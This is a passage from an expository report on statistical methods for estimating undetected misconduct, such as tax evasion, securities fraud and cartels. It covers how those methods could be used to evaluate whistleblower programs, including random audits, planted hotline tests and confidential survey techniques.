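The multiplier was 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, so every dollar of evasion the examiners found in 1985 implied $1.96 in total. The 90% confidence intervals ran from about 1.6 to 2.4.

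The best reason to believe these numbers is that the IRS had reached nearly the same total by a different method. In a 1976 IRS study, people with access to information records that the original examiners had lacked re-examined some audited returns and found considerable additional evasion. The IRS used multipliers that came mostly from that study to estimate evasion by people who filed returns at $46.2 billion for 1982, compared with Feinstein's estimate of $47 billion.

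Other results from the model are less reassuring. It implied that examiners missed a larger share of overstated deductions than of hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. When Feinstein treated all overstated deductions as detected and estimated only the hidden income, the 1985 multiplier rose to 2.77, increasing total estimated evasion by about 40%. Senior examiners also appeared worse than junior ones in 1982 but better in 1985. Feinstein suggests the senior staff had improved, but the model may simply not be very stable.

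The estimates also depend on the best examiners' detection rate, because the other examiners' rates are measured against it. That rate ranged from about 75% to more than 90% across versions of the model. If it were 75% instead of 90%, an average detection rate of 50% would fall to about 42%, and a multiplier of 2 would rise to 2.4. Feinstein proposes giving a set of reference cases to a few outstanding examiners, whose results could serve as a benchmark for everyone else's.

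The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen. Feinstein says this agrees with IRS "folklore", but the assumption would be much riskier for unverified tips from whistleblowers.

### The two-equation probit

Researchers who study corporate fraud usually don't know which official looked at which company, so they rely on the companies' characteristics. The standard tool is a probit model that Dale Poirier published in 1980 and Tracy Yue Wang later adapted to securities fraud. A probit models a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each company a score that combines its known characteristics with a random part that follows a bell curve, and the outcome is "yes" if the score is above zero.

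Poirier's model has two such scores, one for committing fraud and one for getting caught. The researcher sees a case only if both are above zero. As Wiggins and Poi, in *Bivariate probit with partial observability and a single dependent variable*, explain to users of the statistics program Stata, there is only one observed outcome, which is the product of two hidden ones. Its probability is

P(case) = Φ₂(a + bx, c + dz, ρ)

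where x stands for characteristics that affect committing fraud, z for those that affect detection, and ρ for the correlation between the two random parts. Φ₂ is the probability that both scores are above zero. The researcher estimates a, b, c, d and ρ from the cases.

Separating the equations for fraud and detection matters because a characteristic can have opposite effects on the two, as Wang (2005) points out in *Securities Fraud*. Suppose that complicated accounts raise the share of firms committing fraud from 10% to 15% but lower the chance of detection from 45% to 30%. Detected fraud would then occur at 4.5% of firms with or without complicated accounts. A researcher who looked only at detected cases would conclude that complicated accounts don't matter, even though fraud is 50% more common among firms that have them.

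The model needs an exclusion restriction, which is a characteristic that affects either whether firms commit violations or whether inspectors detect them, but not both. Suppose inspectors catch 40% of violations at every firm, and financial pressure raises the share of firms that commit one from 10% to nearly 100%. The share of firms with a recorded violation then rises from 4% and levels off at 40%, which is the detection rate. But if financial pressure also made violations easier to detect, the recorded share would keep rising as detection improved, and researchers couldn't tell where it would otherwise have leveled off.

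It is hard to find a characteristic that affects whether misconduct is detected but not whether it is committed. Press attention makes fraud easier to discover, but managers know when journalists are watching them and may behave better. Almost anything that visibly raises the chance of getting caught will deter some people, and so belongs in the equations for both detection and commission. The identity of the tax examiner is a good exception, because taxpayers file their returns before they could know who will examine them.

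Corporate fraud data also contain too few cases to come near a plateau. *A Bayesian Partial Identification Approach to Inferring the Prevalence of Accounting Misconduct* (Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou, 2014) uses data in which the SEC cited firms for accounting violations in only 0.5% of firm-years (one firm observed for one year). The height of the plateau then depends on the assumption that the random parts follow a bell curve, which nobody can check. In an extreme case that Feinstein describes, both chances follow exponential curves, and researchers can estimate only the product of average prevalence and average detection likelihood, however many cases they have.

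Rainey and Jackson (2017), in *Unreliable Inferences About Unobserved Processes*, tested the model on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They found that when the variable of interest affects both whether people commit misconduct and whether it is detected, small and unavoidable errors in the model's assumed shape can produce large biases, even in big samples. The same errors do little or no harm when both outcomes are visible. This is a serious problem for evaluating whistleblower programs this way, because a program that works should affect both misconduct and its detection.

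Accounting researchers are more optimistic. Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, re-examined three earlier studies of restatements with the two-equation probit. They conclude that separating the two probabilities is important for interpreting such results, and suggest that future restatement studies consider it. The advice is sensible, but the two-equation probit isn't necessarily more reliable when the two models disagree.

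*Illegal insider trading* (2019) shows how hard it can be to separate the equation for misconduct from the equation for detection. It reports that the SEC's budget, its past indictments and the party affiliations within the agency all affect the detection of insider trading, and that recent enforcement actions deter insiders from trading illegally. Both findings are plausible, but if insiders pay attention to enforcement, past indictments probably affect whether they trade illegally as well as the SEC's chance of catching them.

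### Giving a range

Hahn and colleagues accept that the cases can't determine a single figure. They use the same identity as Dyck and colleagues, but apply it separately to firms with each set of characteristics x:

prevalence(x) = φ(x) ÷ θ(x)

where φ(x) is the chance that such a firm commits misconduct and gets caught, and θ(x) is the detection likelihood. The data are informative about φ, so the researchers estimate it with a flexible method that doesn't impose a particular curve. About θ the data establish only that it lies between φ and 1, because prevalence can't exceed 100%. With a caught rate of 0.5%, prevalence could be anything from 0.5% to 100%. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow down the answer without settling it.

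To get a more useful range, the researchers state their assumptions about detection and then vary them. They studied 25,889 firm-years between 2004 and 2010 from 6,641 profitable American firms. They assumed that misconduct has a 30% chance of discovery on average, and that discovery is about six times as likely at the firms most often in the news as at firms with no coverage. They also assumed a lower chance of discovery in the later years, because the SEC had had less time to act. In a second version, they assumed that misconduct was harder to detect at firms with a lot of cash and easier to detect at firms with high incomes. They also varied how far individual firms could depart from these patterns and the maximum probability of misconduct at any one firm. Estimated prevalence did not exceed 15% in any of the eight combinations of assumptions.

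The 15% estimate is much higher than 0.5% ÷ 30%, or 1.7%, because the researchers divide firm by firm, and firms with a very low detection likelihood can add a lot to the total. Suppose 0.5% of firms in each of two equally large groups get caught, and the detection likelihood is 55% in one group and 5% in the other. The average detection likelihood is still 30%, but prevalence is 0.9% in the first group and 10% in the second, or about 5.5% overall. A researcher who is wrong about the hardest-to-catch firms can therefore be very wrong about the total.

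Hahn and colleagues also compared their more flexible method with the two-equation probit on 2,000 simulated firms. The probit was clearly more accurate when it assumed the right shape for the relationship. When the true relationship was curved in a way the probit didn't allow, its estimates were badly wrong, while the flexible method did reasonably well. However, the researchers gave their method an advantage by supplying the correct detection likelihoods, and they acknowledge that incorrect ones could have made its estimates badly wrong too.

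They note that their result agrees with an early draft of the Arthur Andersen study. This is weak confirmation, because they assumed a detection likelihood close to the Andersen study's estimate of one-third. They acknowledge that similar assumptions will lead to similar conclusions.

They assumed that misconduct is about twice as likely to come out in industries where employees can bring qui tam suits, such as health care and defense manufacturing. That may well be true, but it is the effect an evaluator of whistleblower programs would want to measure, so the resulting estimates can't be used as evidence for it.

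### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, then the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The same calculation works for two lists of violations. If n₁ violations are on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is

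**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Suppose a company's hotline finds 40 violations and an audit finds 50, of which 10 were also reported to the hotline. The hotline therefore caught 20% of the violations the audit found. If it also caught 20% of all violations, the total is 40 ÷ 0.2 = 200. The hotline and audit together found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different violations, which would leave 120 undetected.

Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make a violation more likely to be on the other. Suppose there are 200 violations, with 40 on one list and 50 on the other, but hotline tips trigger audits and raise the overlap from 10 to 20. The estimate becomes 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100. The lists contain 70 different violations, so the company would think that 30 remained undetected when the true number was 130. The more closely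 the auditors followed up the tips, the lower the estimate would be.

The same error can occur even if the auditors never hear about the tips. Suppose half of the 200 violations are easy to find and half are impossible to find. The hotline finds 40% of the easy ones, and the audit independently finds 50%. The hotline again has 40 violations, the audit has 50, and 20 are on both lists. The estimate is 100, which counts all the easy violations and none of the impossible ones.

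Let a be the chance that the hotline finds a particular violation and b the chance that the audit does, with E for the average over all violations. If the two searches don't influence each other, then with enough data the estimate approaches

N × E[a] × E[b] ÷ E[ab]

An estimate of total violations based on the overlap between employee reports and audits is too low whenever employees tend to report the same violations that auditors tend to find, which is probably the usual situation. It can be too high if auditors deliberately skip violations already reported to the hotline. With an overlap of 5 violations, the estimate would be 400.

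Small overlaps also make the estimate imprecise. With 200 violations and two independent lists, chance could easily produce an overlap between 5 and 15, giving an estimate between about 130 and 400. A company would need much longer lists to detect even a fairly large change from one year to the next.

### Firms caught more than once

Competition authorities rarely have two independent lists of cartels, but they catch some firms repeatedly. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) treats each year as another attempt to catch the same firms, as capture-recapture studies do with animals. The data cover 492 firms that the European Commission caught in cartels between 1984 and 2005, of which 94 were repeat offenders.

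The method records each firm's history as a row of ones and zeros. A firm with the history 1, 0, 1, 0 was caught in the first and third years only. It must still have been catchable in the second year, since the Commission caught it again later, so that year counts as a miss. Let p be the chance of catching a catchable firm in a given year. Let s₁ be the chance that a firm remains catchable in the year after it has been caught, and s₂ the chance that it remains so in any other year. The probability of the history after the first capture is then

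s₁(1 − p) × s₂p × [(1 − s₁) + s₁(1 − p)]

The bracket is needed because the firm may have stopped being catchable before the final zero, or it may have remained catchable and escaped. This is the clean-record problem again, but the repeated captures help solve it. Ormosi estimates that s₁ is 29% and s₂ is 88%. With those values, if p were 15%, about 3% of caught firms would go on to have this history. The estimates are the values that best fit the histories of all 492 firms.

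A firm can stop being catchable because it closes, gives up price-fixing, or learns to hide it perfectly. The model can't distinguish these cases. A low s₁ might therefore mean that punishment works, or that it teaches firms to hide price-fixing better.

Ormosi found that the Commission caught fewer than 20% of catchable firms in all but three of the years, and often fewer than 10%. Ormosi summarizes this as less than a fifth of cartels being discovered, but these are yearly rates. A firm that faced a 15% chance of being caught every year for six years would have a 62% chance of being caught at some point.

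The true yearly detection rate could be lower still, because the estimate covers only firms that the Commission caught at least once, and firms it never caught are presumably harder to catch. Large companies also have many divisions, any of which might join a cartel, so a whole company is easier to catch than a single division. For these reasons Ormosi treats the estimate as an upper limit. But the estimate may also be too low, because it treats a firm as catchable for the whole time between its two captures. If repeat offenders take long breaks from price fixing and leave no evidence to find, the estimate counts missed detections when there was nothing to detect.

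Unlike most of the others, this method gives a separate rate for each year, so it can show changes over time. Ormosi's rates peaked around 1993 and 1998. The second peak came soon after the Commission introduced its leniency program in 1996, but the Commission also set up a special cartel unit in 1998, and the method can't separate their effects.

### Detection rates from how long cartels last

The most widely used estimates of cartel detection come from a method that Bryant and Eckard published in 1991. They assume that new cartels form at a steady rate and that every existing cartel has the same chance of ending at any moment, however old it is. Durations then follow an exponential distribution, and the yearly rate at which cartels end is

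λ = 1 ÷ average duration

Short durations imply a high rate. If discovery is what ends cartels, then λ is also the rate of detection.

Galano and García Oré applied this to Peru in *Probability of Cartel Detection* (2026). They started with 63 cases that the Peruvian competition authority had decided since 1992. They dropped those that involved only public recommendations to coordinate, those without clear dates, and a few others, which left 44 cartels. These lasted 3.5 years on average, so λ is 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29 a year. The chance that a cartel ends within a year is 1 − e^(−0.29), or 25%, with a confidence interval of 18% to 31%. The table shows this estimate alongside others collected in their paper and by Harrington and Wei.

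| | Cartels | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1961–1988 | 184 | 13–17% |
| European Union, 1969–2007 | 86 | 13% |
| Spain | – | 11% |
| More than 20 developing countries, 1995–2013 | over 200 | 24% |
| Peru, 1992–2024 | 44 | 25% |

The estimate is higher for Peru than for the European Union because the cartels Peru caught were shorter. They may have been shorter for many reasons, so the estimates don't show that Peru is almost twice as good at catching cartels. Galano and García Oré also divided the cases by period and estimated 61% a year under Peru's first competition law and 17% under its successor. They warn that this difference may only reflect the shorter cartels in the earlier period, and say it isn't evidence that enforcement was stronger then.

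They also tested whether a cartel's chance of ending stays constant as it ages. They fitted a more flexible curve with a shape parameter that equals 1 if the chance is constant and is below 1 if older cartels are less likely to end. The estimate was 0.81, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.03. The test came close to rejecting a constant chance at the 5% level but didn't, and with only 44 cartels it could easily have missed a real decline.

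The bigger problem is the one that Harrington and Wei identified in the American data: cartels also collapse by themselves, so these rates are only upper limits on the chance of discovery. If e is the share of cartels that end each year and ρ is the yearly chance of discovery, the share that the authorities never find is

1 − ρ ÷ e

With Peru's e of 25%, the authorities find every cartel if ρ is also 25%, but miss 80% of them if ρ is 5%.

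A brief to an American appeals court cited duration studies for the claim that more than two-thirds of such conspiracies go undetected, but the studies can't support it. Harrington admits once mistaking the upper limit on the chance of conviction for the actual chance.

The mistake can affect penalties. Peru's authority sets fines by dividing a cartel's illegal profits by the probability of detection, and the probability it used averaged about 54% in the cases with data. For $1 million of profit, that gives a fine of about $1.9 million. Using 25% would give $4 million, and the right fine could be higher still if many Peruvian cartels collapsed unnoticed. The comparison is loose because the 25% is an annual rate, while the authority applies its figure to the profits of a whole cartel.

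### Which methods could work for whistleblower programs

The table lists what each method would need and the assumption most likely to fail.

| Method | Records needed | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing examiners | Who handled each case | How much the best examiners miss |
| Two-equation probit | Characteristics of firms with and without cases | Something affects only committing or only detection |
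| Ranges | The same, plus stated beliefs about detection | The beliefs about the hardest-to-catch firms |
| Two lists | Two sets of violations that can be matched | The lists are independent |
| Repeat offenders | The dates when each firm was caught | Firms remain catchable between captures |
| Durations | Start and end dates | Offences end only through discovery |

Outsiders could already apply the duration method to qui tam suits, since court papers often describe when the conduct began and give the date of filing. But it would be the least informative method, because many frauds end when a contract runs out or a manager leaves, and these never produce a lawsuit. If a program deterred short, careless frauds, the remaining ones would last longer on average, and detection could wrongly appear to have become worse.

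The two-equation probit is also easy to run on public data, but it has the problem that Rainey and Jackson identified. To avoid it, an evaluator would need something that makes employees more likely to report without making managers more careful. Advertisements by whistleblower lawyers in some cities and not others might do this until managers saw them too. Without something like that, reporting ranges, as Hahn and colleagues do, is a more honest use of the same data. An evaluator could ask how much detection would have to improve for a program to be worthwhile, and whether any believable set of assumptions rules out an improvement that large.

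An agency could compare its own staff the way Feinstein compared tax examiners, if it assigns tips to them in rotation. If some investigators confirm violations in 12% of their tips and others in 6%, the second group must be missing at least half of the real violations in its tips. The agency could then give a sample of closed tips to its best investigators, as Feinstein suggested for tax returns, to find out how many violations those investigators miss themselves. This would measure only violations that were reported but that the agency failed to confirm, not those that nobody reported.

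For whistleblower programs, the best of these methods is probably comparing two lists of cases, but most existing pairs of lists are unsuitable. For example, OSHA must pass allegations of financial misconduct to the SEC, so matching OSHA's retaliation complaints with the SEC's tips would show a large overlap for administrative reasons, and the estimate of hidden fraud would be much too low. Two lists of accusations would also include false ones, which would inflate the estimated total if they appeared on only one list.

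A company or agency could get a better pair by combining its hotline with audits of randomly chosen sites and withholding the hotline's records from the auditors until they finished. Even if employees reported only the most obvious violations, this wouldn't distort the estimate as long as the auditors were equally likely to find every kind. In the formula for the error, b would be the same for every violation, so E[ab] would equal E[a] × E[b] and the error would be zero. The total would still omit violations that even a careful auditor can't recognize.

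## Random audits, planted tests and confidential surveys

Auditors can estimate misconduct by checking randomly chosen sites, even without a hotline to compare against. The sample doesn't depend on complaints, so it includes violations that nobody would have reported. Researchers can also send a reporting channel test cases with known answers, or ask employees in confidence about misconduct they have seen.

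### Random audits of tax returns

Most IRS audits target returns that look suspicious, so their results don't describe the average taxpayer. For research, the IRS also audits some returns at random. The first round of its National Research Program covered about 46,000 returns between 2001 and 2004, according to Accounting Today's *National research program provides tax gap measure*. The IRS included a larger share of high-income returns so that it would have enough to study separately.

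Researchers correct for this by weighting each audited return according to its chance of selection, which they know because the IRS set it. The same kind of weights would undo the bias in public cases, but there the chances are unknown. If a tax authority audits one in 100 rich taxpayers and one in 9,900 others, each rich taxpayer's audited return counts 100 times in the national total, and each of the other audited returns counts 9,900 times.

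The IRS combines its random audits with other data to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. For tax year 2022, it projected a gap of $696 billion, or about 15% of all tax owed (former IRS official Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). Of this, $539 billion came from people and companies that filed on time but reported too little. The IRS expected to collect about $90 billion of the gap eventually, leaving $606 billion. The next update was due in the fall of 2025, but the 2022 figure was still the latest in mid-November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*, 2026).

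These estimates are much less useful for judging a recent policy than they look. The IRS made its 2022 projection by taking audits of returns from 2014 to 2016 and adjusting the results to match the returns people filed for 2022. When announcing the projection, the IRS (2024) reported that voluntary compliance had remained steady, but some of that steadiness comes from the method. A whistleblower program that began in 2019 and halved evasion on every kind of income could not have shown up in those audits.

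Auditors also miss some misconduct. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Tax Gap* (2024) that the IRS uses a statistical technique of the kind Feinstein developed to add the evasion its examiners failed to find. This correction raises the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so nearly half of the estimate is money that no auditor found. GAO warns that the IRS doesn't know whether the correction is too large or too small because it hasn't studied why examiners miss evasion.

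The problem is probably worst where outside records are scarce. Johnson reports that people state their wages with 99% accuracy, because employers also report them to the IRS, but misreport about 55% of income for which the IRS gets little or no information from others. Examiners have less to check that income against, so an insider who knows the real accounts would be more valuable.

Much of the tax gap comes from people who misread the rules, make mistakes or can't afford to pay, rather than from fraud. In *Tax Fraud* (2026), GAO estimates that fraud, meaning willful misrepresentation, costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The top of that range is less than half of the tax gap, although the estimate includes some kinds of hidden economic activity that audits of filed returns would miss.

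### Improper payments in Medicare

Medicare, the American health insurance program mainly for older people, also uses random sampling. In traditional Medicare, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service, reviewers draw a random sample of claims, request the medical records, and check whether each payment met Medicare's rules. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) estimates that 6.55% of traditional Medicare payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper. The previous year's estimate was 7.66%, or $31.70 billion. For all of Medicare, including private plans and drug coverage, the 2025 total was $56.7 billion, according to MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress.

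The improper payment rate fell in the same year that the number of qui tam suits under the False Claims Act jumped, but that does not by itself show that the suits were deterring fraud.

But an improper payment is one that doesn't meet the program's requirements or that a reviewer couldn't check. Most of the improper payments CMS found couldn't be checked because the paperwork was insufficient. A doctor who treated a patient properly but kept poor notes would add to the total, while a clinic that billed for tests nobody performed and forged the records to match could pass the review. The amount of fraud could be well below 6.55% of payments or above it, and the rate could fall because doctors kept better records. CMS warns that the rate is not a measure of fraud. It wrote in an older version of the fact sheet, reprinted by InsuranceNewsNet, that most improper payments are not due to fraud.

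To measure fraud, auditors would have to check something the cheat doesn't control, for example by asking a random sample of patients whether they received the tests. CMS doesn't seem close to doing this. In *Medicare*, published in November 2026, GAO found that CMS's process for managing fraud risks doesn't assess how likely each risk is or how much damage it could do.

### Testing corporate hotlines

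Random audits look for misconduct, while planted tests check whether a reporting channel works once somebody uses it. In the best-known planted test, described in *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Soltes sent made-up concerns to the hotlines of large American companies in 2017.

Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 companies in two stock indexes of large and medium-sized firms, and planned to send each one four inquiries by web form or email, in random order over two months. Soltes had also wanted to use the telephone, but operators recorded the same story too differently for the test to be consistent across companies. Some companies had no usable web or email channel, which left 638 inquiries. Soltes counted an inquiry as closed if the company shut it without a reply or didn't respond within two weeks. Automatic acknowledgments didn't count as responses.

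| Concern | Sent | Closed without a timely reply |
|---|---|---|
| A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for a child's school | 152 | 15 (9.9%) |
| A department is holding back invoices | 161 | 12 (7.5%) |
| A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 19 (11.6%) |
| A manager favors staff who drink with a client, and the reporter's religion forbids drinking | 161 | 18 (11.2%) |
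| All | 638 | 64 (10.0%) |

The companies answered about 90% of the inquiries, usually within a week. The differences between the four topics could easily be due to chance. Soltes concludes that critics exaggerate when they dismiss hotlines as legal window-dressing, which seems right for large companies. Soltes left out smaller companies, which often have no full-time compliance staff and may do worse.

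Submitting a report was harder than getting a reply. Soltes also called every telephone hotline and followed every web link. Of 231 companies that could be tested, 49 (21%) had at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected number, a broken page or an email address that bounced messages. At one company, the employee who answered the anonymous line said Soltes had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and apologize. Another company's anonymous email address accepted messages only from staff accounts. At least 16 of the 53 obstacles would have blocked a report through that channel. The others included 20 links to a hotline vendor's general website, which told users to ask their own company for the right page. The published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), also reports obstacles at about a fifth of companies.

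A prompt reply doesn't mean that the company would have dealt with the problem. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer about the parking lot without asking for more details, and they split almost evenly between yes and no. Some called it a good way to support the community, while others called it a possible improper payment. Two companies sent the question about invoices to human resources, although it concerned possible accounting fraud. Soltes also recounts how an audit manager at the security company ADT discovered more than seven hotline calls about one theft scheme, going back two years, that nobody had properly investigated. The scheme cost over $100,000, and a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

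### What a small number of tests can establish

Planted tests avoid the main difficulty with real cases, because the tester knows how many there were. If a company plants n test reports and its staff handle k of them correctly, the channel's success rate is simply p̂ = k ÷ n. With few tests, the uncertainty is large. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

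[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. The intervals below are for a channel that passes 80% of its tests.

| Tests | Passed | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

Ten tests can hardly distinguish an excellent channel from one that fails half the time. Even a channel that mishandles 14% of reports would pass 20 tests in a row about 5% of the time. The formula gives an interval of 87–92% for the response rate in Soltes's results, though the real interval is probably somewhat wider because inquiries to the same company aren't independent.

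Small numbers of tests are still good at finding gross failures. If an email address returns every message, one test is enough.

The success rate of a channel is only part of the detection likelihood for misconduct that employees might report:

**Pr(caught through the channel) = Pr(someone notices) × Pr(they report it) × Pr(the channel handles it correctly)**

If employees notice half of all violations, report 30% of those they notice, and the channel handles 80% of reports correctly, it catches 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 12% of violations. Handling every report correctly would raise the total to only 15%. Doubling the share of noticed violations that employees report would raise it to 24%.

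### Keeping tests realistic without doing harm

A success rate from planted tests applies to real reports only if the tests resemble them. Compliance officers told Soltes that the first drafts were too precise and too neatly formatted, so he made them more casual. He also mixed in the other topics, partly because fewer than 2% of hotline reports concern accounting and several accounting complaints in a row would have looked odd.

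Soltes had to make the study less realistic for legal and ethical reasons. The university's lawyers worried that a company might spend money investigating a false claim and then sue. Soltes therefore asked about things that might become misconduct, used words such as "suppose", and didn't respond when companies wanted more information. If a form required an answer about whether the reporter was an employee, Soltes ticked the box but added a note declining to give an actual position. Soltes also agreed never to name the companies. These precautions were sensible, but because of them the study measured how companies answer questions about possible misconduct, which is easier than investigating an accusation against a colleague.

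A company that tests its own channel (an AI developer, for example) can go further, because it can get consent. It could tell its investigators that a few reports each year will be tests, without revealing which ones. Someone outside the team would keep a sealed list and stop each test before it led to an accusation against a real person. Investigators who suspect a drill may still respond less urgently to a genuine report, and employees may wonder whether the company is using fake reports to find out who complains. The company should therefore explain the tests openly and never use them to trap people who report. Investigators who correctly guess which reports are tests may also take extra care with them, which would make the measured success rate too high.

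### Asking employees what they have seen

Hotline records don't include people who saw misconduct and stayed silent. NAVEX, the largest hotline vendor, found that its median client received 1.4 reports per 100 employees in 2016, according to Soltes. That would be a fairly high rate of reporting if 5 in every 100 employees had seen misconduct, but a very low one if 40 had.

A confidential survey can estimate how much of the misconduct that employees see goes unreported. It asks them whether they saw misconduct in the past year, whether they told anyone, and whom they told.

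| | Employees | Share of those who saw misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | 2,000 | 100% |
| Told anyone at the company | 1,200 | 60% |
| Used the hotline | 150 | 7.5% |
| Told an outside authority | 20 | 1% |

In this company, 800 witnesses did not report internally, and all of them stayed silent except any who went straight to an outside authority. Fewer than a tenth of witnesses used the company's hotline, mainly because most people who spoke up went to a manager instead. A reward program that persuaded another 20 people to contact an authority would double the number of outside tips, but at least 760 witnesses would still be silent.

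Surveys can also miscount misconduct. Several people may have seen the same incident, so witnesses can outnumber violations, and some misconduct has no witnesses. Employees may misjudge what the rules forbid. A new program can also raise the number of people who say they saw misconduct by teaching them to recognize it. Asking about specific acts, such as backdating a document, would reduce this last problem.

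The most serious difficulty is that employees may not believe the survey is confidential. Those who fear retaliation have good reason to tell their employer they saw nothing, and those who took part in the misconduct have even more reason to do so.

### Letting people answer without exposing themselves

Survey researchers can estimate how common something is without learning whether it applies to any particular person. In a list experiment, they divide employees at random into two groups. The first group receives four harmless statements, such as "I commute by train". The second receives the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have seen a colleague falsify a safety record". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true. If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.05, the difference of 0.15 means about 15% of employees have seen a colleague falsify a safety record.

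The protection disappears for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because an answer of "five" shows that every statement is true of them. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

In a randomized response survey, chance decides whether a person answers truthfully. Each employee privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one say "yes" whatever the truth is, those who roll a six say "no", and everyone else answers honestly. Nobody but the employee knows the roll, so a "yes" might mean nothing. If π is the true share of employees who have seen a falsified record, then

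share saying "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6)π

Suppose 30% say "yes". Then π = (0.30 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667 = 20%.

The protection is only partial. Someone who has seen a falsified record says "yes" five times out of six, so the chance that a person who says "yes" has seen one is (0.20 × 5/6) ÷ 0.30, or about 56%. That is far from proof, but well above the 20% for employees in general.

Both methods protect privacy but make the estimates less precise. With 1,000 employees in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the list experiment's estimate of 15% has a 95% interval of roughly 6–24%. Asking all 2,000 directly would give an interval of 13–17% if everyone told the truth. The randomized response estimate of 20% would have an interval of about 16–24% with 1,000 employees.

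Employees also have to follow the instructions, and some who have seen nothing will refuse to say "yes" just because of a die roll. If a tenth of employees always say "no", the share saying "yes" falls from 30% to 27%, and the estimate falls from 20% to about 15.5%. Indirect questions are worth the trouble when fear would keep most people from answering a direct question honestly. For milder misconduct, a direct question from an outside organization that employees trust is probably better.

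### Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits

The best evidence on how to interpret hotline volume comes from Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). They obtained nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. They measured how actively each company used its system by combining the number of reports, the amount of information in them, and how often managers looked at them.

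In a research summary published by NAVEX Global (2018), Stubben and Welch report that companies whose use of internal reporting was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements. More internal reports were also not associated with more reports to regulators. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), they conclude that a large number of reports is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early and doesn't necessarily indicate more problems.

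This is strong evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a corrupt company, but weaker evidence that reports prevent lawsuits. Good managers probably encourage employees to speak up, read their reports, and also treat people well enough to avoid lawsuits. The measure of use includes how often managers looked at reports, so it is partly a measure of good management. NAVEX supplied the data and sells hotlines, which calls for some caution, although few other organizations could have provided so many reports.

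A company can also have a hotline but do little with the reports it receives. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, as real ones usually do. It raises the danger that such a system makes a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

### Telling a healthier channel from more wrongdoing

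Stubben and Welch found a pattern across many companies, but a manager or regulator usually wants to know why reports rose at one company. Suppose a company keeps 100,000 safety records a year. Its hotline receives 400 accurate reports of falsified records one year and 600 the next, each about a different record. The reports alone are consistent with all three explanations below.

| | Falsified records, first year | Falsified records, second year | Share reported |
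|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier channel | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10%, then 15% |
| More wrongdoing | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10%, then 10% |
| Healthier channel, less wrongdoing | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10%, then 20% |

A random audit of the records separates the three because it estimates the middle columns without using the hotline. The share reported is the number of reports divided by the estimated number of falsified records. If the auditors found falsification in 4% of records in the first year and 3% in the second, violations fell, and reports rose because employees had become twice as likely to report each violation.

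The auditors don't have to catch every falsified record. If they recognize only 60% of them in both years, they will find 2.4% and then 1.8%. Both figures are too low, but the fall of a quarter is correct, and so is the doubling of the share reported, because the error is the same in both years and cancels out of the comparison. This makes random audits more useful for tracking change than for measuring how much misconduct exists, provided the company uses the same methods each year and doesn't give the auditors the hotline's reports.

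The audits have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 3%, the company would need to check about 5,300 records each year. With only 1,000 a year, an apparent fall of this size could easily be due to chance. A company that can't check that many could audit a smaller sample of the records where falsification would do the most harm, or combine several years of results before drawing a conclusion.

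## Separating deterrence from detection

Random audits could show whether misconduct fell after a whistleblower program began, but economists who study existing programs rarely have such audits. Instead, they have looked for signs of deterrence in the timing of cases, Medicare spending, and companies' published accounts.

### How much harm might the law prevent?

The European Commission estimated that consumers gained €7.2 billion in 2010 from the cartels it broke up. That figure leaves out cartels that never formed because firms feared getting caught. Davies and Ormosi (2014), in *The economic impact of cartels and anti-cartel enforcement*, try to fill the gap. Let H be the harm that cartels would do in a year if there were no law against them. The law deters a share d of this harm, and the authority detects a share q of what remains:

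deterred harm = dH

detected harm = (1 − d)qH

undetected harm = (1 − d)(1 − q)H

If d is 50% and q is 21.5%, every $1 of detected harm implies $4.65 of deterred harm and $3.65 of undetected harm.

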